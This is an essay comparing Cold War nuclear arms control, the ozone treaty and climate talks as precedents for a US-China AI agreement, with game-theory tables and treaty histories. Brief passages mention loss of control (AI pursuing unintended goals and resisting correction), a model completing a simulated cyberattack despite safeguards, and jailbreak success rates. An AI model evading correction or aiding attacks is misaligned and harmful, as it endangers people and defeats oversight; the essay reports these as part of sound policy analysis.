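# Nuclear, Ozone and Climate Agreements Between Rival States as Precedents for AI

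## Three records of agreement and the question about AI

Rival states sometimes agree to limit a danger that threatens them all, and sometimes fail to. Friendly states do not always agree more easily than enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union were capitalist and communist enemies, yet they began to limit their nuclear arms by treaty in 1972. Most of the governments that negotiated over climate change from the 1990s onward were not enemies, and most accepted the same basic science, but their talks deadlocked over who should cut emissions first and whose economies were entitled to grow.

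ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes the United States and China as racing to build ever more powerful artificial intelligence (AI) while both voice concern about its dangers. People who ask whether the two countries could agree on limits tend to cite nuclear, ozone or climate agreements as a precedent.

**Nuclear arms.** Washington and Moscow capped their long-range missiles in 1972, abolished their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles in 1987 and cut their long-range arsenals from 1991. Much of this arms control has since broken down. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, and Russia suspended its participation in New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, in 2023 (McNamara, 2024, *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*).

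The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has joined, production of the chemicals has almost stopped, and the layer is slowly recovering.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries but not from developing ones, and the United States never ratified it. The Copenhagen conference of 2009 produced an accord that was not legally binding, and global emissions kept rising.

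### What counts as success

"Success" can mean at least four things here: that governments signed, that the states that matter took part, that they complied, or that the danger shrank. An agreement can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the states that had targets and stayed in met them, partly by buying credits from abroad, but global emissions rose.

People care most about an agreement's effect on the hazard, which is also the hardest thing to establish. In 1960 John F. Kennedy feared that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by 1964. In 2023 nine states had nuclear weapons. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a collection of excerpts, gives these figures and lists many possible causes. Alliances, export controls, sanctions and inspections all operated alongside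 the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, so the treaty's own contribution is unknown.

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law. A political statement is a joint or parallel declaration by governments that creates no legal duty. The military analyst Paul Scharre, in a passage that AI Safety Fundamentals reprints, points out that states have routinely broken binding treaties and have sometimes shown restraint without any formal agreement. He thinks the main reason for restraint is fear of retaliation in kind. In the Second World War, Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none, but not against enemies that could retaliate with them.

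### Opposed systems and opposed ideas of development

Rivals can disagree about how to govern a country, but also about what a country needs in order to develop and who owes what to countries that have not yet developed. The Soviet Union and the United States disagreed about nearly everything in politics, but neither argued that the other owed it extra warheads because of past injustice.

In the climate talks, the division was between countries that had grown rich on coal and oil and those that had not. India, a democracy, and China, a one-party state, both insisted that the rich countries move first. They could cite a principle already in the 1992 United Nations climate convention, "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, all states share a duty to act, but their duties differ according to how much each has contributed to the problem and its capacity to act.

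AI may combine both quarrels. The American and Chinese political systems are opposed, and the two countries also seem to want different things from the technology. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts American attempts to build artificial general intelligence with China's interest in practical uses and in spreading AI through the economy. United States export controls also limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which adds a grievance about development to the contest over power.

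### Three games

Game theory helps explain why restraint is hard in some situations and easy in others. In the tables below, two states each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. Each cell lists State A's payoff first and State B's second, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are illustrative.

In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting, here by racing, whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint.

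| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. A promise alone doesn't change this, because each side still gains by breaking it.

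The two states can sustain restraint if they face this choice repeatedly. Suppose they face it every year, and each restrains until the other races, then races for good. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). It therefore does no better by cheating if it values next year at least half as much as this one. The agreement is then self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it even without an outside authority to compel it.

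That only works if each side notices cheating and no single round is decisive. The second condition may not hold for AI. In another excerpt reprinted by AI Safety Fundamentals, the scholars Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe observe that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can strike back after any attack. They see no obvious point at which further advances in AI would likewise stop adding much.

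The second table describes an assurance game, in which each side restrains itself if the other does.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither state gains by cheating a partner that restrains, since restraint is then worth 4 and racing only 3. But each needs to trust the other, because a state that restrains alone gets the worst result. If A puts the chance that B will restrain at *p*, restraint is worth 1 + 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so A should restrain only when *p* is above one half. Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, can be enough to raise *p* above that level.

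Rivalry can turn this game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because states may care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with the rival. Suppose each side subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 − 2 = 2 to A, while racing against a restrained B is worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Mutual racing is worth 1, and restraint against a racing B is worth −0.5. Racing is now better for A whatever B does. The only change is in how much each side minds the other's success, since the hazard is the same.

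In the last case restraint pays even alone. Game theorists call it a harmony game.

| Harmony game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

State A gains 2 from restraint, whatever state B does, so it hardly needs a treaty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the United States was in a similar position on ozone, because it expected the benefits of cutting ozone-depleting chemicals to far exceed the cost.

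Agreements among many states face the further difficulty of free riding, or enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without restraining oneself. In a simple example, ten states each decide whether to make a cut. Each cut brings a loss of 3 to the state that makes it and a benefit of 1 to each of the ten states. If all ten cut, each gains 7 overall. If one holds back while the other nine cut, it gains 9. Every government can work this out, and if all of them act on it, none cuts. Two superpowers watching each other have less room to free ride, since neither can go unnoticed among many states.

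Much of the argument over AI is about which table applies, and the two governments may be using different ones.

### The hazards, and the money

Loss of human control is the most disputed of the AI hazards at issue. It means that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend and people can no longer stop or correct it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) classify the underlying fault as misalignment and stress that it can arise even when everyone involved means well. McNamara notes that some experts see little hard evidence that AI threatens human existence.

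Non-state groups such as criminals or terrorists could use AI to mount a cyberattack or design a pathogen. Government testers have begun to measure parts of this risk. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to let anyone download it. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) centres its review of treaty proposals on two dangers, malicious use and malfunction.

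The third hazard is military escalation. AI in weapons, warning systems or command posts could speed up or misread a crisis and lead to a war that neither state chose.

All three can be shared hazards, dangers that can harm both rivals no matter which one causes them. Not everything officials call an AI risk is a shared hazard. In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten the country's political and ideological security. Chen was referring to its use by "hostile forces", according to ABC News. That is largely a fear of opponents, and an opponent may not share it.

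AI's economic stakes are very different, and restraint might mean giving up economic gains. McNamara writes that nuclear weapons are confined to military security, while AI reaches into the whole of society. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. How much an agreement would cost therefore depends heavily on what it covers. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would cost neither economy much, but a cap on frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, could cost both a great deal.

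### Where American and Chinese AI stand

In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the leading American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In April the American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. On cyber skills alone, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from CAISI's British counterpart, AISI, puts two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

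Other figures suggest the race is nearly level. Caixin Global reported a gap of 2.7 percent between the top models, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October. These differences in score need not contradict a lag of months, because a few points on a test can take half a year to gain. Rankings also change quickly. ABC News reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September.

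The gap may now be widening. A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and American labs have become better at stopping rivals from training on the answers of American models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say that Z.ai's next flagship is late and that Moonshot's interval between major releases could double to a year or more. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. The two countries are further apart in computing power than in their models. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that in 2027 the United States will have seven times the computing power available to Chinese firms if Washington bargains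 with Beijing over access, and twelve times if it enforces its controls strictly.

The size of a state's lead affects the chance of agreement, but not always in the same direction. A state that is behind may see a freeze as a plan to keep it there. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports this interpretation of why the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. But closely matched rivals may be the most tempted to cut corners on safety.

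### What three cases can show

The nuclear treaties prove that enemies with opposed systems can agree to limit a danger, and the climate talks prove that shared science is not enough to produce a deal. But three cases cannot show how often rivals in such a position succeed. People remember these three because they are famous, and dramatic cases are more likely to become famous. One database of environmental agreements lists over 3,000, according to an essay in the online magazine Meer, but no such list includes the treaties that nobody managed to negotiate.

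The cases also differ in many ways at once. Nuclear arms control involved two main parties and hardware that satellites could often detect. The ozone treaty dealt with a modest chemical industry, and the climate talks with the energy supply of nearly 200 countries. If arms control succeeded where the climate talks stalled, the reason might be the number of parties, how much they had to give up, the ease of checking compliance, or fear, and three cases are too few to tell which.

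Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI and reports similar warnings in them that history offers no direct counterfactuals and that a single case is a sample of one. Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that it supplies concepts and warnings even where the technologies differ. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. Studying more cases helps too. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines chemical, biological and export-control arrangements alongside nuclear ones, including cases where states broke the rules.

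The right comparison may also change as AI develops. RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that a nuclear-style structure could suit AI that poses serious risks, takes large resources to build and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. It suggests the governance of genetic engineering as a more suitable model if dangerous AI becomes easy to obtain.

Those who compare AI to nuclear arms expect two wary powers to strike bargains out of fear, without any need for goodwill. Those who compare it to ozone think a core group of leading states could restrain themselves for their own benefit, then make it worthwhile for others to join. Those who compare it to the climate talks expect a standoff over who commits first, with each side making its commitment depend on the other's. Some therefore favour limited steps on narrow dangers, while critics of any deal with a rival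 fear that it would hold back only the side that kept it.

These views differ on four questions. Does restraint benefit each side on its own? Can each side check the other without exposing its secrets? Do opposed goals for development block agreement, even between states that fear the same hazard? Must a disaster or settled science come before an agreement?

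## The case that AI resembles nuclear arms control

Between 1963 and 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed more than a dozen agreements to make nuclear war less likely or less destructive, while preparing to fight one against each other. They backed opposite sides in wars across Asia, Africa and Latin America, traded very little with each other, and expected each other's systems to fail. Their record of agreements is evidence against the view that Washington and Beijing are too hostile to agree on AI.

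The argument for the parallel is that enemies can make agreements without trusting each other as long as both fear the same catastrophe. A nuclear war would have ruined both the United States and the Soviet Union whoever started it, so each had its own reasons to make one less likely. Neither could win the arms race, since the other could always build enough weapons to retaliate. Each could also monitor the other well enough to detect serious cheating. If American and Chinese leaders came to fear losing control of AI as much as American and Soviet leaders feared nuclear war, they would have the same reason to bargain.

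It took the superpowers almost two decades to get that far, and they began with a failure.

### Who would give up what first

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. That March, advisers led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the Los Alamos laboratory, proposed handing them over in stages to an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant with a military use (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). It would spread the plants among several countries so that no state would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

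Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, changed it. Baruch wanted violators punished swiftly, with no Security Council veto to protect them, and wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The survey would give the United States information it badly wanted, and it could still withdraw and keep its bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and, within three months of the treaty taking effect, destroy the existing ones, which only the United States had. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

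So each plan asked the other side to give up its advantage first. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, made this point at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were that the Americans didn't know about its scientific progress or its uranium, and that Baruch was asking Moscow to reveal both before Washington decided whether to continue.

The Soviet position did move a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on papers from Stalin's files, describes how a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the Soviet case looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have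 given the bomb up. In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and since Moscow had a veto in the Security Council, the plan could not go ahead. A further Soviet proposal in 1947 also failed. It closely resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty of two decades later, according to a 1986 article in the IAEA Bulletin by a former adviser to the French delegation.

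Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the talks. Many American officials expected the United States to keep its nuclear monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, compared American and Soviet industry to an automobile and an oxcart. A government that expects to stay ahead has little reason to make concessions for a deal, and Stalin did not want to sign one while the Soviet Union was behind. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

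### The moratorium and the Cuban Missile Crisis

By the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs. Fallout from their tests was a shared hazard because the wind carried it across borders to people on both sides. In 1958 the two countries and Britain stopped testing while they tried to negotiate a permanent ban, though no treaty bound them to the pause.

The talks stalled over inspection. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans and the British wanted to send inspection teams. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, often said that three visits a year were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Moscow also wanted three people, rather than a single administrator, to head the detection system. It wanted a veto over the system's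 operations as well, according to the encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

The pause lasted almost three years, although France, which had not joined it, began testing in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1962 the four nuclear powers set off a record 178 explosions. The informal pause required no inspectors or ratification, which made it easy both to start and to leave.

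In October of that year the two countries came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Khrushchev had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, within range of much of the United States. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. Some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb them, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without permission from Moscow. The same day American warships dropped small charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

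Neither leader had ordered the two incidents of 27 October, either of which could have led to a war that both men wanted to avoid. This part of the crisis most resembles current worries about AI, because Kennedy and Khrushchev had reason to fear their own forces as well as the enemy's. They had also found it hard to communicate, and one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link, the hotline, which cost almost nothing and did not limit any weapons.

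They then returned to the test ban. Moscow had gone back to refusing all inspections, but in a letter of 19 December 1962 Khrushchev offered to allow two or three a year, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts. The Americans had lowered their demand to seven, and neither side would move further.

The negotiators secured a treaty by leaving out underground tests, which they could not agree how to check. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground as long as the radioactive debris stayed inside the testing country. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each side could detect the banned tests with equipment it already had, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Each side kept all its weapons and could go on designing new ones, but measured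 fallout, which had brought people onto the streets in protest, began to drop towards natural levels.

Fear after the Cuban missile crisis probably helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, and by 1963 they had already worked out which parts of it were easy to agree on.

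### How communists could sign with capitalists

Orthodox Leninists believed that war was inevitable as long as capitalist empires existed. Khrushchev revised this in 1956, telling a party congress that the socialist countries were now strong enough to deter an attack, so war could be avoided. Khrushchev (1959), in *On peaceful coexistence*, made this case to American readers in the magazine Foreign Affairs. He proposed that the two systems renounce war as a way of settling disputes and compete economically, and he predicted that communism would win because it worked better. Lenin himself had set a precedent in 1918, when he had no army fit to fight and accepted a humiliating peace with imperial Germany to save the revolution.

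A Soviet negotiator could therefore sign a treaty with capitalists and remain a good communist. The class struggle would continue through propaganda, trade unions and support for revolutions abroad. Nuclear war was an exception because, as the Soviet party told its Chinese counterpart in 1963, an atomic bomb would kill workers and capitalists alike.

Many Americans thought this was a trick. A CIA memorandum, *Comments on Khrushchev's Article in Foreign Affairs* (1959), complained that Khrushchev had ignored the communist movement's aims of world conquest and its constant subversion. The diplomat George Kennan also questioned the Soviet leaders' sincerity in *Peaceful Coexistence* (1960), his reply to Khrushchev. They may well have been right, but the test ban did not depend on Soviet sincerity, because American instruments would have detected an explosion in the atmosphere.

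Mao's China rejected both the doctrine and the treaty. Beijing treated coexistence as a betrayal of the revolution and called the test ban a fraud to protect the existing powers' nuclear monopoly. It tested its own bomb in October 1964. Communist governments drew opposite conclusions from the same texts, probably in large part because they held different positions in the nuclear arms race.

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a statement of principles agreeing that differences in ideology and social system were no obstacle to normal relations. Ideology may be a smaller obstacle now. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the powers of the 1940s were much closer to a zero-sum contest, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, than today's great powers are.

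### The bargains of 1968 and 1972

With the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the superpowers turned to a danger they shared as nuclear powers, the spread of the bomb to many other countries. The treaty recognised five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other country that joined promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it was not diverting material from civilian plants. In return, these countries got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

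The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was very unequal, since it let the superpowers keep all their weapons and build more without limit. Nearly every state has joined anyway, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built bombs, and North Korea left and built them too.

Four years later, in May 1972, the superpowers accepted limits on themselves in two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side's defences against such missiles to two sites with 100 interceptors each, and from 1974 to one site.

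The reasoning behind a treaty against missile defences was that a country able to shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Its rival would build more missiles to get through the defences, leaving both countries poorer and no safer. If both left their cities exposed, neither could gain by attacking.

Each side checked the other's compliance through national technical means, its own remote monitoring such as satellites, and neither let inspectors in. Satellites could count missile silos because a silo is a large hole that takes many months to dig. The two governments agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and not to deliberately hide weapons from them. They also set up a standing commission where each could raise suspicions in private. Monitoring detected at least one important violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar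 near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the breach for years, admitted it in 1989 and took the radar down.

In the same week of May 1972, the US and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Their ships had been shadowing, crowding and sometimes hitting each other, and their aircraft had been flying low over the other side's decks. They agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, stop simulating attacks and use common signals. Officers met every year to review complaints, and they kept meeting through years when relations between the two countries were very bad. The agreement did not require either side to give up any ships.

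### Inspectors on the ground

The superpowers signed a second SALT treaty in 1979, but the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan and the United States never ratified the treaty. The next major agreement came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power and accepted the kind of inspections that his predecessors had called spying.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent station outside one missile factory in each country. The complete ban made their job simpler because finding a single missile would prove cheating, whereas under a cap they would have had to count every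 missile.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 applied similar methods to long-range weapons, and New START renewed them in 2010. Under New START, an inspector could pick a missile and count its warheads, which the host country covered to hide their design.

| Agreement | Limits | How each side checked | What each side kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Freeze on long-range missile launchers: for the US about 1,050 on land and up to 710 at sea; for the Soviet Union about 1,600 and up to 950 | National technical means | All bombers; the right to put more warheads on each missile |
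| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites; on-site inspections for 13 years | Missiles on ships and aircraft; all long-range missiles; the warheads from the destroyed missiles |
| START, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each, under agreed counting rules | Satellites; exchanges of data; on-site inspections | Warheads in storage; short-range nuclear weapons |
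| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads each | Satellites; exchanges of data; up to 18 inspections a year | Warheads in storage; short-range nuclear weapons |

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,000 by the mid-2020s. The end of the Cold War explains much of the fall, and some of the deepest cuts in short-range weapons came from parallel announcements in 1991 that no treaty required. Still, the treaties let each government cut its long-range forces while watching the other do the same.

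### The treaties lapse

Nearly all of this is now gone. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned, which Russia denied. Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing New START's main limits while the two sides worked out a replacement. President Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China. Lewis and Stein, in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two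 sides talked. When the six months were up, an official source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Reagan and Gorbachev had signed the same sentence about nuclear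 war 41 years earlier. The INF Treaty followed within about two years of that earlier statement. The Arms Control Association is unimpressed by the new promise of dialogue because the three countries, with Britain and France, have held one since 2010 without tangible results.

China is a large part of the difficulty. It has always refused three-way cuts, saying its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035, and argue that treaties between Washington and Moscow alone are no longer adequate. As in 1946, a state that is behind is declining to freeze its position. This matters directly for AI because China is one of the two states that would have to agree.

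The collapse of these treaties weakens the claim that nuclear agreements are self-enforcing. Missiles are as destructive as they were in 1987, yet fear of them did not preserve the treaties. Still, the ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, the INF Treaty more than thirty, and START and New START limited long-range forces for most of the three decades after 1994. A much shorter AI agreement would satisfy people who are worried about the next few years.

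### Nuclear lessons in writing about AI

The 43 works that Hatz reviewed fall into four groups. The first looks at the uncertain early years of nuclear technology, and the second at strategy between rival powers. The third proposes international institutions and agreements, and the fourth draws lessons for domestic safety rules from nuclear power regulation. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses, but accept it for military AI.

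Several of the strategists model their proposals directly on nuclear precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals could attack the infrastructure it would need. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, combines domestic regulation with sharing the benefits of AI and restricting supplies to states that stay out. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", a version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that would let a limited number of states have advanced AI, subject to rules on its use, and give other states a share of the gains.

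Critics of the most popular institutional proposal, an IAEA for AI, say that uranium is much easier to track than software, that private companies dominate AI, and that governments do not agree about AI's risks as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Baker is more hopeful, arguing that verifying an AI treaty could become only about as hard as verifying a nuclear one if governments focus on chips and start developing the methods early. Hickey concludes from the INF Treaty that inspectors must be able to tell a banned system from a permitted one.

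Hatz finds that the comparison gives these writers concepts and warnings, and also makes it more acceptable for them to discuss radical ideas, since governments once seriously discussed giving the bomb to an international authority. That seems fair, but people who cite arms control as a precedent usually claim more than this, and having a vocabulary for a problem does not show that anyone can solve it. Hatz also chose only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so we can't learn from the review how many researchers considered the comparison and dropped it.

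Knight and Singer draw a narrower comparison with the Cold War in the Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026). They recall that American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about technology that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States made its enemy's weapons safer because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. Knight and Singer think the same reasoning applies to AI models that anyone can download, because a criminal could use a poorly guarded Chinese model against either country. They cite American government tests in which standard tricks for getting round a model's safeguards worked 94 percent of the time on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and 8 percent on comparable American models.

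Under the proposal, the two governments would exchange methods for safety testing and building safeguards. American and Chinese experts could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, without revealing the attacks that worked. They could compare the filters that sit outside a model, but not its inner workings. Nobody would have to slow down, and the proposal is explicitly not meant to slow innovation.

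This is probably the easiest nuclear precedent to follow, because it requires so little of either side. It is closer to the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement than to SALT or START. But two studies in Hatz's review suggest complications. Ding found that sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies took close technical cooperation and considerable trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that investing in safety can increase the overall danger if it encourages the racers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

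### The technical race, and the arsenals already built

Critics of the comparison reply, with good evidence, that arms control capped numbers while the technical race went on. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the Limited Test Ban Treaty did little to slow the superpowers, though it helped to slow the spread of the bomb by making testing much more expensive. The superpowers moved their testing underground, where about three quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place.

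SALT I is a worse case. Its Interim Agreement limited launchers but not warheads, and engineers had just learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. In August 1972 the foreword to a study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee (1972) expressed the hope that the end of the "deadly, costly competition" might be in sight, but the American stock of long-range warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, and the Soviet stock grew even faster.

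A limit on AI chips could fail in the same way. Developers would look for ways to get more out of each chip, as missile designers got more out of each launcher. Technical progress is itself a large part of what people fear about AI, so an agreement that capped only the hardware might achieve very little.

The superpowers did sometimes stop a technology, however. The ABM Treaty banned the development and testing of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, and for thirty years neither country built a defence of its whole territory. They could agree to this partly because missile defences need big radars and flight tests, which the other side can see. The record is encouraging for banning a particular kind of AI system that rivals can observe from outside, but much less so for controlling the general pace of research.

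The other objection is that agreement may come too late. The United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 20 atomic bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, and they did not limit their missiles until 1972. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, argue that even the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other. If AI follows the same course, the United States and China will agree only after both have built the systems they fear. Waiting that long might be tolerable with weapons that do no harm until someone fires them, but it would be a poor plan for an AI system that its makers could not switch off.

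The superpowers did ban nuclear weapons from Antarctica in 1959, from orbit in 1967 and from the seabed in 1971, before either had put any there. They also banned biological weapons in 1972, though the Soviet Union secretly broke that treaty. But neither had much use for missiles in Antarctica, and it is easier to renounce something you don't want, whereas the United States and China both want frontier AI very badly.

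The mutual vulnerability that Boudreaux and colleagues describe may come sooner for some AI hazards than for others. Models from both countries can already help attackers break into computer networks, so both governments already have reason to fear cyberattacks. To guard against loss of control, they would have to act on a forecast, and neither Cold War superpower ever gave up a weapon it valued because of one.

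## The case that AI resembles the ozone treaty

In 1987 governments agreed to cut the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, largely to prevent skin cancers that were forecast to appear decades later.

Supporters of this precedent argue that a treaty can work without much trust if countries gain more by joining than by staying out. Only a few companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, and they could find substitutes at a modest price. The treaty's rules also helped reluctant countries join and penalised those that didn't. Supporters see a parallel in AI because few companies make advanced chips. If the leading states restrained themselves, they could use access to those chips to get other states to join.

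### From spray cans to Montreal

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a chain reaction. Molina and Rowland had predicted this from chemistry, without any observed damage to the ozone layer. An executive of DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the idea was "purely speculative".

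Concern about the ozone layer led American shoppers to cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential sprays. The cut was large because the United States accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use, and it cost very little because few people minded giving up spray cans.

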